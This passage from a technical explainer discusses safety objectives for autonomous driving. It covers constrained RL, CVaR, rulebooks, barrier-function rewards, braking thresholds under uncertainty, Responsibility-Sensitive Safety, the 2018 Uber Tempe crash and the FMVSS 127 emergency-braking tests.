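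Training may also fail to meet the limit. Li, Kooij and Spaan tested several constrained methods in SMARTS, a driving simulator in which other traffic reacts to the car. The car earned a point per metre and 30 points for reaching its goal. It incurred a cost of 10 for a collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side or leaving its route. The limit was a cost of 0.01 per drive, which allows one event in 1,000 drives, or two in the 2,000 test drives. The table gives the number of unsafe events and, in brackets, the number of drives that ran out of time.

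| Method | Overtaking | Crossroads | T-junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian method (SACLag) | 196 (2) | 53 (0) | 81 (0) |
| Optimistic exploration (ORAC, modified) | 100 (887) | 19 (12) | 33 (86) |
| Constrained exploration (COX-Q) | 103 (0) | 14 (0) | 21 (5) |

When the predicted cost is over the limit, COX-Q, the team's own method, tries only actions predicted neither to raise the cost nor to lower the reward. It had the fewest unsafe events at both junctions, but still had 7 times as many as the limit allows at the crossroads and about 10 times as many at the T-junction. When overtaking, it had about 50 times the limit. The team trained each method only once, so small differences between methods mean little.

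The limit may have been impossible to meet when overtaking, because other vehicles in the simulator change lanes instantly and without signalling. The team set it close to zero to push the cost as low as possible. If the limit can't be met, the multiplier keeps rising, and safety cost increasingly outweighs progress. That might help explain why ORAC failed to finish 44% of its overtaking drives in time, although COX-Q had the same limit and didn't have this problem.

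### Why a car might learn to leave the road

Li, Kooij and Spaan also describe cost designs that worked less well, but give no figures for them. One design assigned a higher cost to collisions than to lesser infractions, as many driving simulations do. With this design, the car learned to drive off the road instead of learning to avoid collisions.

For example, suppose a collision has a cost of 10, leaving the road has a cost of 5, and an inexperienced policy crashes in 60% of its attempts to cross a junction. Each attempt has an average cost of 6, so leaving the road has the lower cost. Once the policy leaves the road every time, it stops practising the crossing, and its crash rate never falls below 50%, the point at which crossing would have the lower cost. If both events had a cost of 10, trying to cross would have the lower average cost from the start.

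The team found the problem particularly severe when avoiding a collision took several correct actions in a row. Leaving the road takes only one turn of the wheel, so a policy can discover it much sooner.

However, equal costs give a policy no incentive to drive onto an empty verge rather than hit a pedestrian, which is much worse. Designers could start with equal costs and set different ones once the policy can cross the junction, much as others phase in a crash penalty.

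The team also tried letting the drive continue after an unsafe event, but ending it worked better. A car that left the road often stayed there until time ran out, filling the training data with useless experience.

Finally, they tried assigning a cost to danger before any collision, based on the time to collision or on a "risk field" around other vehicles. This sped up early learning, but the final policies were worse than those trained with the simple cost. The team suggests that such measures cover only certain kinds of danger and may discourage the policy from exploring other solutions. For example, a car could have a short time to collision during a manoeuvre that will avoid the collision.

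### Looking at the worst outcomes

An average also hides the difference between many small losses and one large one. Take two policies, each with ten equally likely outcomes:

| Policy | Cost of each outcome | Average | Average of the worst 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Erratic | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 15 | 2 | 8.5 |

A limit on average cost treats the two policies as equally good. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average in the last column, and it favours the steady policy. For returns, where low values are bad, the definition is

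$$\text{CVaR}_\beta(Z) = \mathbb{E}\big[Z \mid Z \le \text{VaR}_\beta(Z)\big]$$

Here $Z$ is the return, $\beta$ is the share of outcomes to average over, and the value at risk, $\text{VaR}_\beta$, is the cutoff for that share. The cutoff alone is a poor measure of danger. If the erratic policy's worst cost rose from 15 to 150, its 20% cutoff would still be 2, while its CVaR would rise to 76.

When crashes are rare, however, CVaR does little that a larger penalty would not. If only the crash is uncertain and its probability is below $\beta$, averaging over the worst fraction $\beta$ of outcomes multiplies the crash's contribution by $1/\beta$. In the van scene, a policy that maximised the average of its worst 25% of outcomes would act as if the crash penalty were four times as large, which isn't enough to correct a penalty that is thousands of times too small. With a penalty of 10,000, this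 policy would swing out instead of squeezing past, as would an ordinary policy with a penalty of 40,000.

CVaR has a more distinctive effect when bad outcomes are common and vary in severity, as they do in most simulated tests. In *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a car to cross a junction without traffic lights. Five networks predicted the distribution of returns, and the policy maximised the average of the worst 25%. The full system also had a safety filter that changed actions that would bring the car too close to something. The filter became stricter when the networks' predictions were uncertain.

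The table compares it with other methods in normal traffic and in a harder test of left turns across dense traffic. "Unsafe" means the drive ended in a collision or traffic violation.

| Method | Normal: finished | Unsafe | Stuck | Dense: finished | Unsafe | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Limit on average cost | 74.5% | 12.4% | 13.1% | 67.8% | 23.1% | 9.4% |
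| CVaR, no filter | 89.4% | 10.1% | 0.1% | 83.3% | 15.5% | 1.2% |
| Fixed filter | 9.2% | 4.6% | 86.2% | 8.5% | 3.4% | 88.1% |
| CVaR with adaptive filter | 92.3% | 4.5% | 3.2% | 86.3% | 7.9% | 5.8% |

In normal traffic, the limit cut unsafe drives by about 40%, but the car got stuck so much more often that it finished no more drives than before. Another method in the study gave each situation its own multiplier, which should prevent the averaging problem described earlier. It did no better, with 13.6% of drives unsafe and the car stuck in 22.1%.

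The CVaR policy was safer and more likely to finish. Some of that gain probably comes from how its networks learn. For a method that also predicted the distribution of returns, but apparently without emphasizing bad outcomes, 14.6% of drives in normal traffic were unsafe.

Li, Yu and colleagues also varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1. At 1, CVaR becomes the ordinary average, which led to more unsafe drives. At 0.1, the car treated normal situations as highly dangerous and froze. A value of 0.25 gave the best balance in this simulator, but another reward or traffic mix could need a different value.

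A planner can use the same measure while driving to choose between candidate trajectories. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) scores 64 candidates under four imagined futures each and estimates a distribution of outcomes for every candidate. It ranks them by the midpoint between the mean outcome and the average of the worst 20%, minus a small penalty for results that vary between futures.

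Adding this ranking step raised the score on the NAVSIM benchmark from 93.9 to 94.2, and on a harder version from 50.6 to 51.3. These gains are small, perhaps because the rest of the system already predicted consequences well. The full system had a better collision score than the planner it was built on (99.5 versus 98.9) but made slightly less progress (88.7 versus 89.1). Four futures are also very few for finding a danger that occurs once in a thousand drives.

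### Ranking the rules

A designer can rank rules by importance instead of setting a penalty or a limit. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe such a system, which they used on self-driving cars at nuTonomy. Each rule scores every possible outcome by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook orders the rules by priority.

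One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which it does better. When all the rules are ranked in a single list, the top rule determines which outcome is better, and the next rule matters only if the outcomes tie on the top one.

A rulebook can also leave the order of some rules unspecified. In one example, which resembles the van scene, the top rule is not to get stuck behind the obstacle and the bottom rule is to keep the path short. The two rules in between, keeping clear of the obstacle and staying in the lane, are not ranked against each other. Passing the obstacle is then better than stopping, but the rulebook doesn't determine whether the car should squeeze past within its lane or swing out of it.

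Censi and colleagues tried both rankings of lane-keeping and clearance from a parked vehicle in nuTonomy's planner. The planned path crossed the lane boundary when clearance ranked higher. When lane-keeping ranked higher, the path stayed in the lane and passed close to the vehicle. Neither ranking required anyone to decide how many centimetres of clearance justify crossing a line.

Another advantage of rulebooks over hard limits is that they always identify a least bad option. If every available action breaks a limit, the limit alone gives no way to choose among them, but a rulebook still ranks a slower collision above a faster one.

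The company's software had about 15 rules at the time. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They argued that the priorities for safety and liability should come from regulation after public debate, with engineers choosing the rest.

### When a tiny gain outweighs everything below it

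A serious drawback of strict ranking is that any improvement on a higher rule, however small, outweighs any loss on the rules below it. In the van scene, ranking crash risk first makes the car wait indefinitely to avoid an extra risk of less than one in a million. Estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the lower rules would hardly ever affect the car's choice.

One experiment by Censi and colleagues shows that the problem can affect collisions as well as delays. Two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it planned to swerve into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before impact. When collisions that were its own fault ranked higher, it planned to stay in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong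 way, although this meant a faster impact than swerving.

Staying in the lane may well be the right choice in that case. But the ranking would give the same result even if staying in the lane led to a death and swerving led only to a scratch, as long as the car was at fault for the scratch and not the death.

A threshold can remove many of these cases. In the clearance experiment, the violation is

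$$\kappa(x) = \max(0,\; C_0 - l_x)$$

where $l_x$ is the sideways gap to the parked vehicle on path $x$ and $C_0$ is the gap that counts as enough. Beyond $C_0$, extra room is worth nothing, so lower rules can decide. The designer could treat crash risk in the same way and count anything below 1 in 100,000 as zero. Waiting and swinging out would then tie, and a rule against getting stuck would make the car swing out.

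A threshold of this kind works like the limit described earlier, except that it applies to each decision and the car can still choose when no option meets it. But if heavy rain pushes the risk of every option above 1 in 100,000, the car must again choose the safest one, no matter how small the difference in risk or how long the delay.

Designers can also give two rules the same rank and combine them in a weighted sum. A large gain on one rule can then outweigh a small loss on the other, but designers have to choose weights again. A practical rulebook is therefore likely to use all three structures, with a strict order between groups of rules, thresholds within rules, and weights between rules of similar importance.

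### A hierarchy made of weights

Reinforcement learning maximises a single number, so a ranking is usually converted into weights. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) takes the idea of a hierarchy from rulebooks and gives each level a quarter of the weight of the one above. Progress and driving risk have a weight of 1, driving style 0.25 and comfort 0.0625. Breaking a traffic rule loses 1 point per step. Crashing, leaving the road or arriving ends the drive, with a penalty or bonus of up to 50 points.

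Rulebooks often put progress last. Abouelazm and colleagues put it near the top because the policy might learn never to move if progress had too small a weight. The levels are added together, so the ranking is not strict, and enough comfort over many steps can still outweigh a little risk.

Their main addition is the risk term, which penalises the car for getting too close to others before any collision happens. For most encounters it has the form

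$$P_{\text{risk}} = \frac{1}{\big(1 + g_x^{\,m} + g_y^{\,n}\big)^4}$$

where $g_x$ is the lengthwise gap between the two vehicles divided by the gap the car should keep in that direction, and $g_y$ is the same ratio sideways. The exponents $m$ and $n$ set how much each direction matters in a given kind of encounter. The penalty is 1 at the point of contact and falls to 1/16 when the gap in one direction reaches the desired size.

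The reward uses this formula twice, once with fixed gaps of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways, and once with gaps that depend on both vehicles' speeds. For crossing traffic, it replaces the speed-dependent version with a penalty that starts when the time to collision falls below 7 seconds.

Abouelazm and colleagues trained policies in CARLA with and without the risk term and tested them at junctions not used in training. The table gives the results from light to heavy traffic.

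| Outcome | Without risk term | With risk term |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 64.0%, 45.5%, 36.3% | 73.1%, 60.6%, 48.4% |
| Collided | 35.5%, 53.9%, 62.7% | 19.6%, 30.5%, 38.8% |
| Left the road | 0.2%, 0.1%, 0.0% | 7.3%, 8.9%, 12.8% |

The paper gives the average fall in collisions as 21%, but this is in percentage points. The relative fall was about 40%. Some of that improvement was offset by more cars leaving the road. In light traffic, collisions fell by 15.9 points while road departures rose by 7.1 points.

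The departures more likely happened because the policy steered too far away from other vehicles to reduce the risk penalty than because the penalties were unequal. The risk term covers vehicles and obstacles, but there is no similar warning near the road edge. Leaving the road always loses 50 points, at least as many as a collision, which loses between 25 and 50 depending on speed.

These results seem to conflict with those from SMARTS, where penalizing danger in advance led to worse final policies. The policies in CARLA still failed in at least a quarter of drives, so they may have been at the stage where extra guidance helps most. The CARLA experiment compared the reward with and without a risk term, so it doesn't show whether the hierarchy itself helped.

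The reward was meant to prevent a car from hitting an obstacle just to end a long wait, and it has no penalty for running out of time. But a stationary car still loses 0.125 points per step for being below its desired speed. After 200 steps, ignoring the discount, it has lost 25 points, as many as it would lose in the slowest possible collision. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loss would level off at 12.5 points, so waiting would always lose fewer points than crashing. Whether the reward favors waiting over crashing therefore depends on the discount factor, which is not part of the hierarchy.

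### Rewards from barrier functions

The safety filter in the CVaR experiment relies on a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ that is positive when the car is safe and negative when it isn't, such as the distance to the van minus a required gap. A common version of the test for each action is

$$h_{\text{next}} \ge (1 - k)\,h_{\text{now}}$$

with $k$ between 0 and 1. If $k$ is 0.1 and the car has 20 metres to spare, its next action can use up at most 2 metres and the one after that at most 1.8. The margin can shrink, but it never reaches zero.

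Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, use this test as a reward. It penalises an action only if the action fails the test, and the penalty grows with the shortfall, up to a maximum. A car stopped a metre behind the van passes because the gap isn't shrinking, whereas a reward based on distance could penalise that car at every step.

They compared the barrier reward with rewards based on distance and on time to collision, in a small-scale simulation of a busy junction. They tried a range of settings for each reward. The policies scored 1 point for each vehicle that got through and lost 1 for each collision, with a small deduction for discomfort.

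| Reward | Average over all settings | Standard deviation | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier function | 7.2 | 1.1 | 8.5 |
| Time to collision | −2.3 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| Distance | −2.8 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

The barrier reward needed much less tuning. It has one safety setting, while the others have two. However, the averages depend on which settings the team included, and adding more poor values would make any reward look worse. With the best settings, the barrier reward outperformed the time-to-collision reward by only about 10%.

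The scores also don't show how safe the policies were, because a policy with 10 successful crossings and 1 collision scores about the same as one with 20 successful crossings and 11 collisions. The team measured safety more directly by calculating how much a safety filter would have had to correct each policy. The best barrier policy needed the least correction, at 1.3%, compared with 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance.

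Using the barrier function as a reward loses its safety guarantee. A filter blocks or changes an action that fails the barrier test, but a policy trained on the reward can still take that action if the expected progress is large enough.

### Guarantees that depend on other drivers

Even a filter's guarantee holds only if the car starts in a safe state, always has an action that passes the test, and correctly predicts the next state, including what other road users will do.

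The filter designed by Li, Yu and colleagues assumes that other vehicles keep a constant velocity. If the car ahead brakes suddenly, the real margin shrinks faster than the filter calculated. They trained a network to correct such errors, but they trained it on random driving in the simulator, so it can be relied on only for traffic that behaves similarly. Their adaptive filter loosens the test whenever uncertainty is below its 95th percentile, which keeps the car moving but breaks the standard guarantee most of the time.

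Xu and Alrifaee's reward uses the positions and actions of all the vehicles at the junction, and their policies receive the other vehicles' states by radio. An ordinary car would have to estimate these from its sensors.

*Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) points out that requiring zero risk at every step can leave the car with no permitted action. Its filter therefore allows a small, capped amount of risk at each step and penalises the car for using it.

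Tail-risk calculations depend on predictions in the same way. The planner in *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) samples possible futures and minimises the average safety violation in the worst of them. If no sample includes a pedestrian stepping into the road, the calculated risk leaves out that danger. *When to Probe and When to Act* (2026) instead assumes that the safety margin follows a bell curve, and it adds a buffer when the car's estimate of the other driver's type is uncertain. If the car classifies an aggressive driver as patient with high confidence, it will leave too little room.

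A limit on average cost holds, at best, for the kind of traffic the policy trained in. The self-play policy in the previous section, for example, would have met a 1% limit on collisions when driving among copies of itself but exceeded it in rule-based traffic.

Rulebooks depend less on such assumptions, since the order of the rules stays the same whatever other drivers do. But the planner still has to predict the outcome of each action. If it wrongly predicts that an oncoming car will slow down, it can follow the rulebook exactly and still choose a path that ends in a collision.

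## When should a car brake for a hazard it is unsure of?

A dark shape in the lane could be a tyre, a patch of new tarmac or a person who has fallen. Braking for tarmac annoys the passengers and may surprise the driver behind, while driving on could kill someone. The car usually has to act before it can identify the shape.

### The braking threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the hazard is real, $F$ the cost of needless braking, and $L$ the harm that braking avoids if the hazard is real. Braking costs $(1-p)F$ on average and driving on costs $pL$, so the car should brake when

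$$pL > (1-p)F \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{F}{F+L}$$

If $L$ is 1,000 times $F$, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. At a probability of 0.2%, the expected loss is $2F$ for driving on and just under $F$ for braking. Braking is the right choice, although 499 of every 500 such stops will be needless.

The weights in the objective determine how probable a crash must be before the car should brake. Suppose a needless stop loses 0.5 points through delay and discomfort. With a crash penalty of 10, the car should brake only when the probability of a crash is above about 5%. With a penalty of 10,000, this threshold falls to 0.005%. A policy trained by RL doesn't calculate a threshold, but the reward favours braking in the same cases. Using a tail-risk measure such as CVaR lowers the threshold.

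The harm also depends on what the object might be. Suppose the perception software gives a 99% chance that an object is a plastic bag and a 1% chance that it is a child. A planner that receives only the most likely label will drive on. If a needless stop does harm $F$ and hitting a child does $1{,}000F$, the expected harm is $10F$ for driving on and about $F$ for braking, so the planner needs both probabilities to choose correctly.

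### Why designers raise the threshold

In a hypothetical example, a fleet records 11,100 doubtful objects. The probability of a real hazard is 0.2% for 10,000 of them, 2% for 1,000, and 50% for 100, which makes 90 real hazards. The table shows what happens at three thresholds if $L$ is 1,000 times $F$.

| Threshold | Needless stops | Missed hazards | Total cost, in units of $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
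| 0.1% | 11,010 | 0 | 11,010 |
| 1% | 1,030 | 20 | 21,030 |
| 10% | 50 | 40 | 40,050 |

Raising the threshold from 0.1% to 1% removes 91% of the needless stops but nearly doubles the total cost. A development team that tested the cars over a hundredth of the distance might easily conclude that the change was an improvement, because it would see needless stops fall from about 110 to 10 and would have about an 80% chance of seeing no missed hazard.

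A higher threshold can be justified if the team underestimated $F$ by leaving out rear-end collisions, or if the perception software overstates small probabilities. If only 1 in 10,000 of the objects it rates at 0.2% is a real hazard, the car should not brake for them. Checking that rate takes a lot of data, because 10,000 such objects would include only about one real hazard.

A better detector avoids much of the trade-off. If it can distinguish most of the 10,000 doubtful objects from real hazards, the car can keep a low braking threshold and still brake less often.

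### How much road a stop takes

The time available for a decision depends on the stopping distance. A car travelling at speed $v$, with a delay $\tau$ before the brakes act and a deceleration $b$ after that, needs

$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

A car that brakes at 6 m/s² after a 0.5-second delay needs 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 78 metres from 100 km/h.

If a car has just enough room to stop, even a short delay in braking causes a collision. At 50 km/h, starting to brake 0.1 seconds late means hitting the obstacle at about 15 km/h, and a full second's delay raises the impact speed to about 46 km/h.

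Many objectives measure danger by time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. This is easy to calculate, but the same value can describe different levels of danger. If a stationary obstacle is two seconds away, a car at 50 km/h can stop in time by braking immediately at 3.5 m/s², while a car at 100 km/h needs 6.9 m/s². If two cars are 5 metres apart on a motorway at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, although the second car would have almost no chance of avoiding a collision if the first braked hard.

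### Looking again before braking

When there is room to spare, the car can wait for another sensor reading. Suppose an obstacle is present in 1 of every 100,000 moments. A sensor detects it 99% of the time, and reports an obstacle in 0.1% of the moments when there is none. After one report, the probability that the obstacle is real is about 1%, because false reports are much more common than obstacles.

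If a second reading also reports the hazard, the probability rises to about 91%. If it shows nothing, the probability falls to about 0.01%, well below the 0.1% threshold. One more reading can therefore be enough to decide whether to brake in most cases. At ten readings a second, a car moving at 50 km/h travels only 1.4 metres while it waits.

This calculation assumes that errors in the two readings are independent. A shadow that looks like an object in one camera frame will probably look like one in the next, so a lidar reading would be more informative than a second frame. Waiting is also a bad choice once the car has no spare distance, as the 0.1-second example shows.

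### Slowing down gently or steering

The car can also ease off while it gathers more evidence. Suppose that hard braking costs 1 point if the hazard is absent and prevents all the harm if it is real. Easing off costs only 0.05 points if the hazard is absent, but leaves 200 of the 1,000 points of harm if it is real. The best choice now depends on the probability as follows:

| Probability of a real hazard | Best choice |
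|---|---|
| Below 0.006% | Drive on |
| 0.006% to 0.47% | Ease off |
| Above 0.47% | Brake hard |

If the car can also ease off, it responds to much weaker evidence but brakes hard less often. When the probability of a hazard is 0.2%, the average penalty is about 0.45 points for easing off, 1 for braking hard and 2 for driving on.

Gentle braking carries a lower penalty partly because it is less likely to cause a rear-end collision. Suppose two cars are travelling 20 metres apart at 72 km/h, and the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front also brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind would need a 30-metre gap to avoid hitting it, so they collide. If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by only about 7 metres. A planner should therefore estimate $F$ from the traffic behind it instead of using one fixed value.

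Steering may be better still at high speed. Moving 2 metres sideways takes about a second at a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², ignoring the time needed to straighten up. The distance the car covers in that time is proportional to its speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. If the car can brake at 6 m/s², steering round an obstacle needs less distance than stopping above about 43 km/h. But the space alongside has to be empty, and swerving for a false detection can cause a worse crash than braking for one.

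### When comfort delays a necessary stop

Objectives often penalise the square of the acceleration, added up over time. Stopping from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $b$ takes $v/b$ seconds, so the comfort cost is

$$w\,b^2 \times \frac{v}{b} = w\,v\,b$$

where $w$ is the weight on comfort. Harder stops cost more even though they end sooner.

The table shows the cost for a car travelling at 54 km/h, 56.25 metres from a stationary object, with $w = 1$ and no delay in the brakes.

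| Braking starts after | Deceleration needed | Comfort cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 2.0 m/s² | 30 |
| 1 second | 2.7 m/s² | 41 |
| 2 seconds | 4.3 m/s² | 64 |
| 2.5 seconds | 6.0 m/s² | 90 |
| 3 seconds | 10.0 m/s² | 150 |

If the car is sure of the hazard, the comfort penalty favours braking at once. If it is unsure, a full stop now incurs a penalty of 30 points even if the road is clear, while waiting two seconds incurs 64 points only if the hazard is real. Waiting then has the lower expected penalty if the probability of a real hazard is below about 47%. Waiting is reasonable as long as the car can determine within those two seconds whether the hazard is real and can still stop afterwards.

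The same discomfort penalty becomes dangerous if the crash penalty is too small. After 2.5 seconds, the penalty for stopping is 90 points. If the crash penalty is 50, the planner loses fewer points by hitting the object, since most rewards don't count the deceleration in a crash as discomfort. The crash penalty must be larger when the hazard is uncertain. If the hazard has a 1% chance of being real, the crash penalty must exceed 9,000 points before a 90-point stop is worthwhile.

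A strict comfort limit can cause a similar failure. With braking capped at 3 m/s², the car in the table cannot stop in time if it waits longer than 1.25 seconds, so it has to be allowed to brake harder than the cap in an emergency.

Limits on jerk also increase stopping distance, because the braking force takes time to build. If deceleration can rise by only 5 m/s² each second, the car takes 1.2 seconds to reach 6 m/s². This adds about as much stopping distance as starting to brake 0.6 seconds later.

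### Driving no faster than the view allows

When a bend or a parked lorry hides the road, the car has no detection to weigh, only the possibility that something is there. It can still choose a speed that would let it stop within the distance it can see. Setting the stopping distance equal to a clear view of $D$ metres and solving for the speed gives

$$v = -b\tau + \sqrt{b^2\tau^2 + 2bD}$$

With 25 metres of clear view, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², the highest safe speed is $-3 + \sqrt{309}$, or about 14.6 m/s. Other assumptions give lower speeds:

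| Delay | Braking | Highest speed for a 25-metre view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 6 m/s² | 14.6 m/s (52 km/h) |
| 0.5 seconds | 3 m/s² | 10.8 m/s (39 km/h) |
| 1.5 seconds | 6 m/s² | 10.5 m/s (38 km/h) |
| 1.5 seconds | 3 m/s² | 8.5 m/s (31 km/h) |

A car that waits one extra second to confirm a hazard has to drive about 14 km/h slower in this case to be able to stop in time.

At 16 m/s, only 5 km/h above the table's first limit of 14.6 m/s, the car would hit a stationary obstacle at about 26 km/h. Driving at the limit instead adds 0.3 seconds over 50 metres of road. Using the earlier values of $20 an hour for the passenger's time and $56,000 for a crash, the slower speed is worthwhile if more than about 1 in 33 million such blind spots hides an obstacle in the lane.

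The formula assumes that the hidden obstacle is stationary and lies beyond the visible stretch. But a pedestrian can step out from behind a van 10 metres ahead while the lane looks clear for much further. The car then has only 10 metres to stop, which limits its speed to about 30 km/h. Few drivers slow to that speed beside every parked van, so a car that always did so would hold up traffic. A planner should therefore again consider how likely someone is to step out, and slow down more outside a school than on an empty industrial road.

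### The gap required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some designers replace these probabilities with a fixed worst case. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of such rules in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe gap is

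$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right)$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the front car suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, while the rear car accelerates at $a$ throughout its response time and then brakes at $b_{\min}$. The formula subtracts the distance the front car covers before stopping from the distance the rear car covers before stopping.

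Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and the rear car might accelerate at 2 m/s² before responding. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s² and the rear car can be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s², the gap must be at least about 40 metres. If both can brake at 8 m/s², the required gap falls to about 13 metres. The time to collision is infinite in both cases because the speeds are equal, so a rule based on it would not flag a gap that is too short under RSS.

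The result depends heavily on what the designer assumes other drivers will do. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead, the rear car would need a gap of about 65 metres rather than 40. On ice, the rear car may not be able to brake at even 4 m/s². RSS has similar rules for crossing traffic and blocked views, and these also need limits on what a reasonable road user might do. Without them, a car could never pass a pedestrian on the pavement at normal speed, because the pedestrian might jump into the road.

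RSS also relies on the perception software to detect objects correctly. If the software misses a cyclist, RSS can't keep the car a safe distance from them, and if it detects a cyclist who isn't there, the car brakes unnecessarily. The car also can't control the gap behind it, so a driver who follows too closely can still hit it, even if that driver would be to blame under RSS.

### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

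On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator in the driver's seat, when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The crash shows how measures against needless braking can lead to a missed hazard. It isn't evidence about policies trained by RL, because engineers had designed the rules for emergency braking.

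According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
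| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions when it predicted its path, so the predictions never reflected the object's steady movement across the road. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. If software effectively assigns a hazard zero probability, the car will not brake for it at any value of $L$.

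The car could have stopped if it had recognised the danger sooner. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and jerk to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a stop would have taken about 42 metres, and the car was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. It planned to steer round the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

The software then detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. During the pause, the system was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not alert the operator when the pause began.

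After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and begin to slow the car gradually. To reduce harm, the car should also brake hard when it can't avoid a collision, because a slower impact is less dangerous. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, a rough calculation puts its speed on reaching her at about 56 km/h with the original jerk limit and just under 40 km/h with the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash. Removing the pause alone would therefore have helped much less than removing it and letting the brakes act faster.

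The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Both companies told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. With its braking system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the system would have worked.

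Uber relied on the operator to intervene in emergencies. If a designer expects an operator to prevent 99% of the harm when the car doesn't brake, $L$ falls to a hundredth of its value, and the threshold for automatic braking rises almost a hundredfold. But this operator had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate management of safety risks as a contributing factor.

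Uber's worry about needless braking had some basis. In the preceding 18 months, its vehicles had been in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB doesn't say how many of these followed needless braking, and a car can also be hit from behind when it stops for a good reason.

After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and kept the Volvo system switched on. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it had lowered its top testing speed from 72 km/h to 40 km/h, so the result may not hold at higher speeds.

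### How the US standard tests emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking in ordinary cars involves the same decision. Nearly all new US vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) now have it under a voluntary agreement, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). A federal standard, FMVSS 127, would make the system compulsory and set minimum performance requirements.

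The tests in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, part of a continuously updated online copy of US federal regulations, cover missed hazards and false activation:

| Test, with no braking by the driver | Speed of the tested car | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped car ahead | 10 to 80 km/h | No contact |
| Car ahead moving at 20 km/h | 40 to 80 km/h | No contact |
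| Car ahead braking | 50 or 80 km/h | No contact |
| Adult crossing the road | 10 to 60 km/h | No contact |
| Child stepping out from behind parked cars | 10 to 50 km/h | No contact |
| Adult standing in the lane | 10 to 55 km/h | No contact |
| Adult walking along the lane | 10 to 65 km/h | No contact |
| Steel plate lying on the road | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of automatic braking |
| Gap between two parked cars | 80 km/h | Less than 0.25 g of automatic braking |

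The pedestrian tests use mannequins, and some of the tests also take place in the dark. Other tests, at up to 100 km/h, check whether the system adds enough braking force when the driver brakes too weakly for a car ahead.

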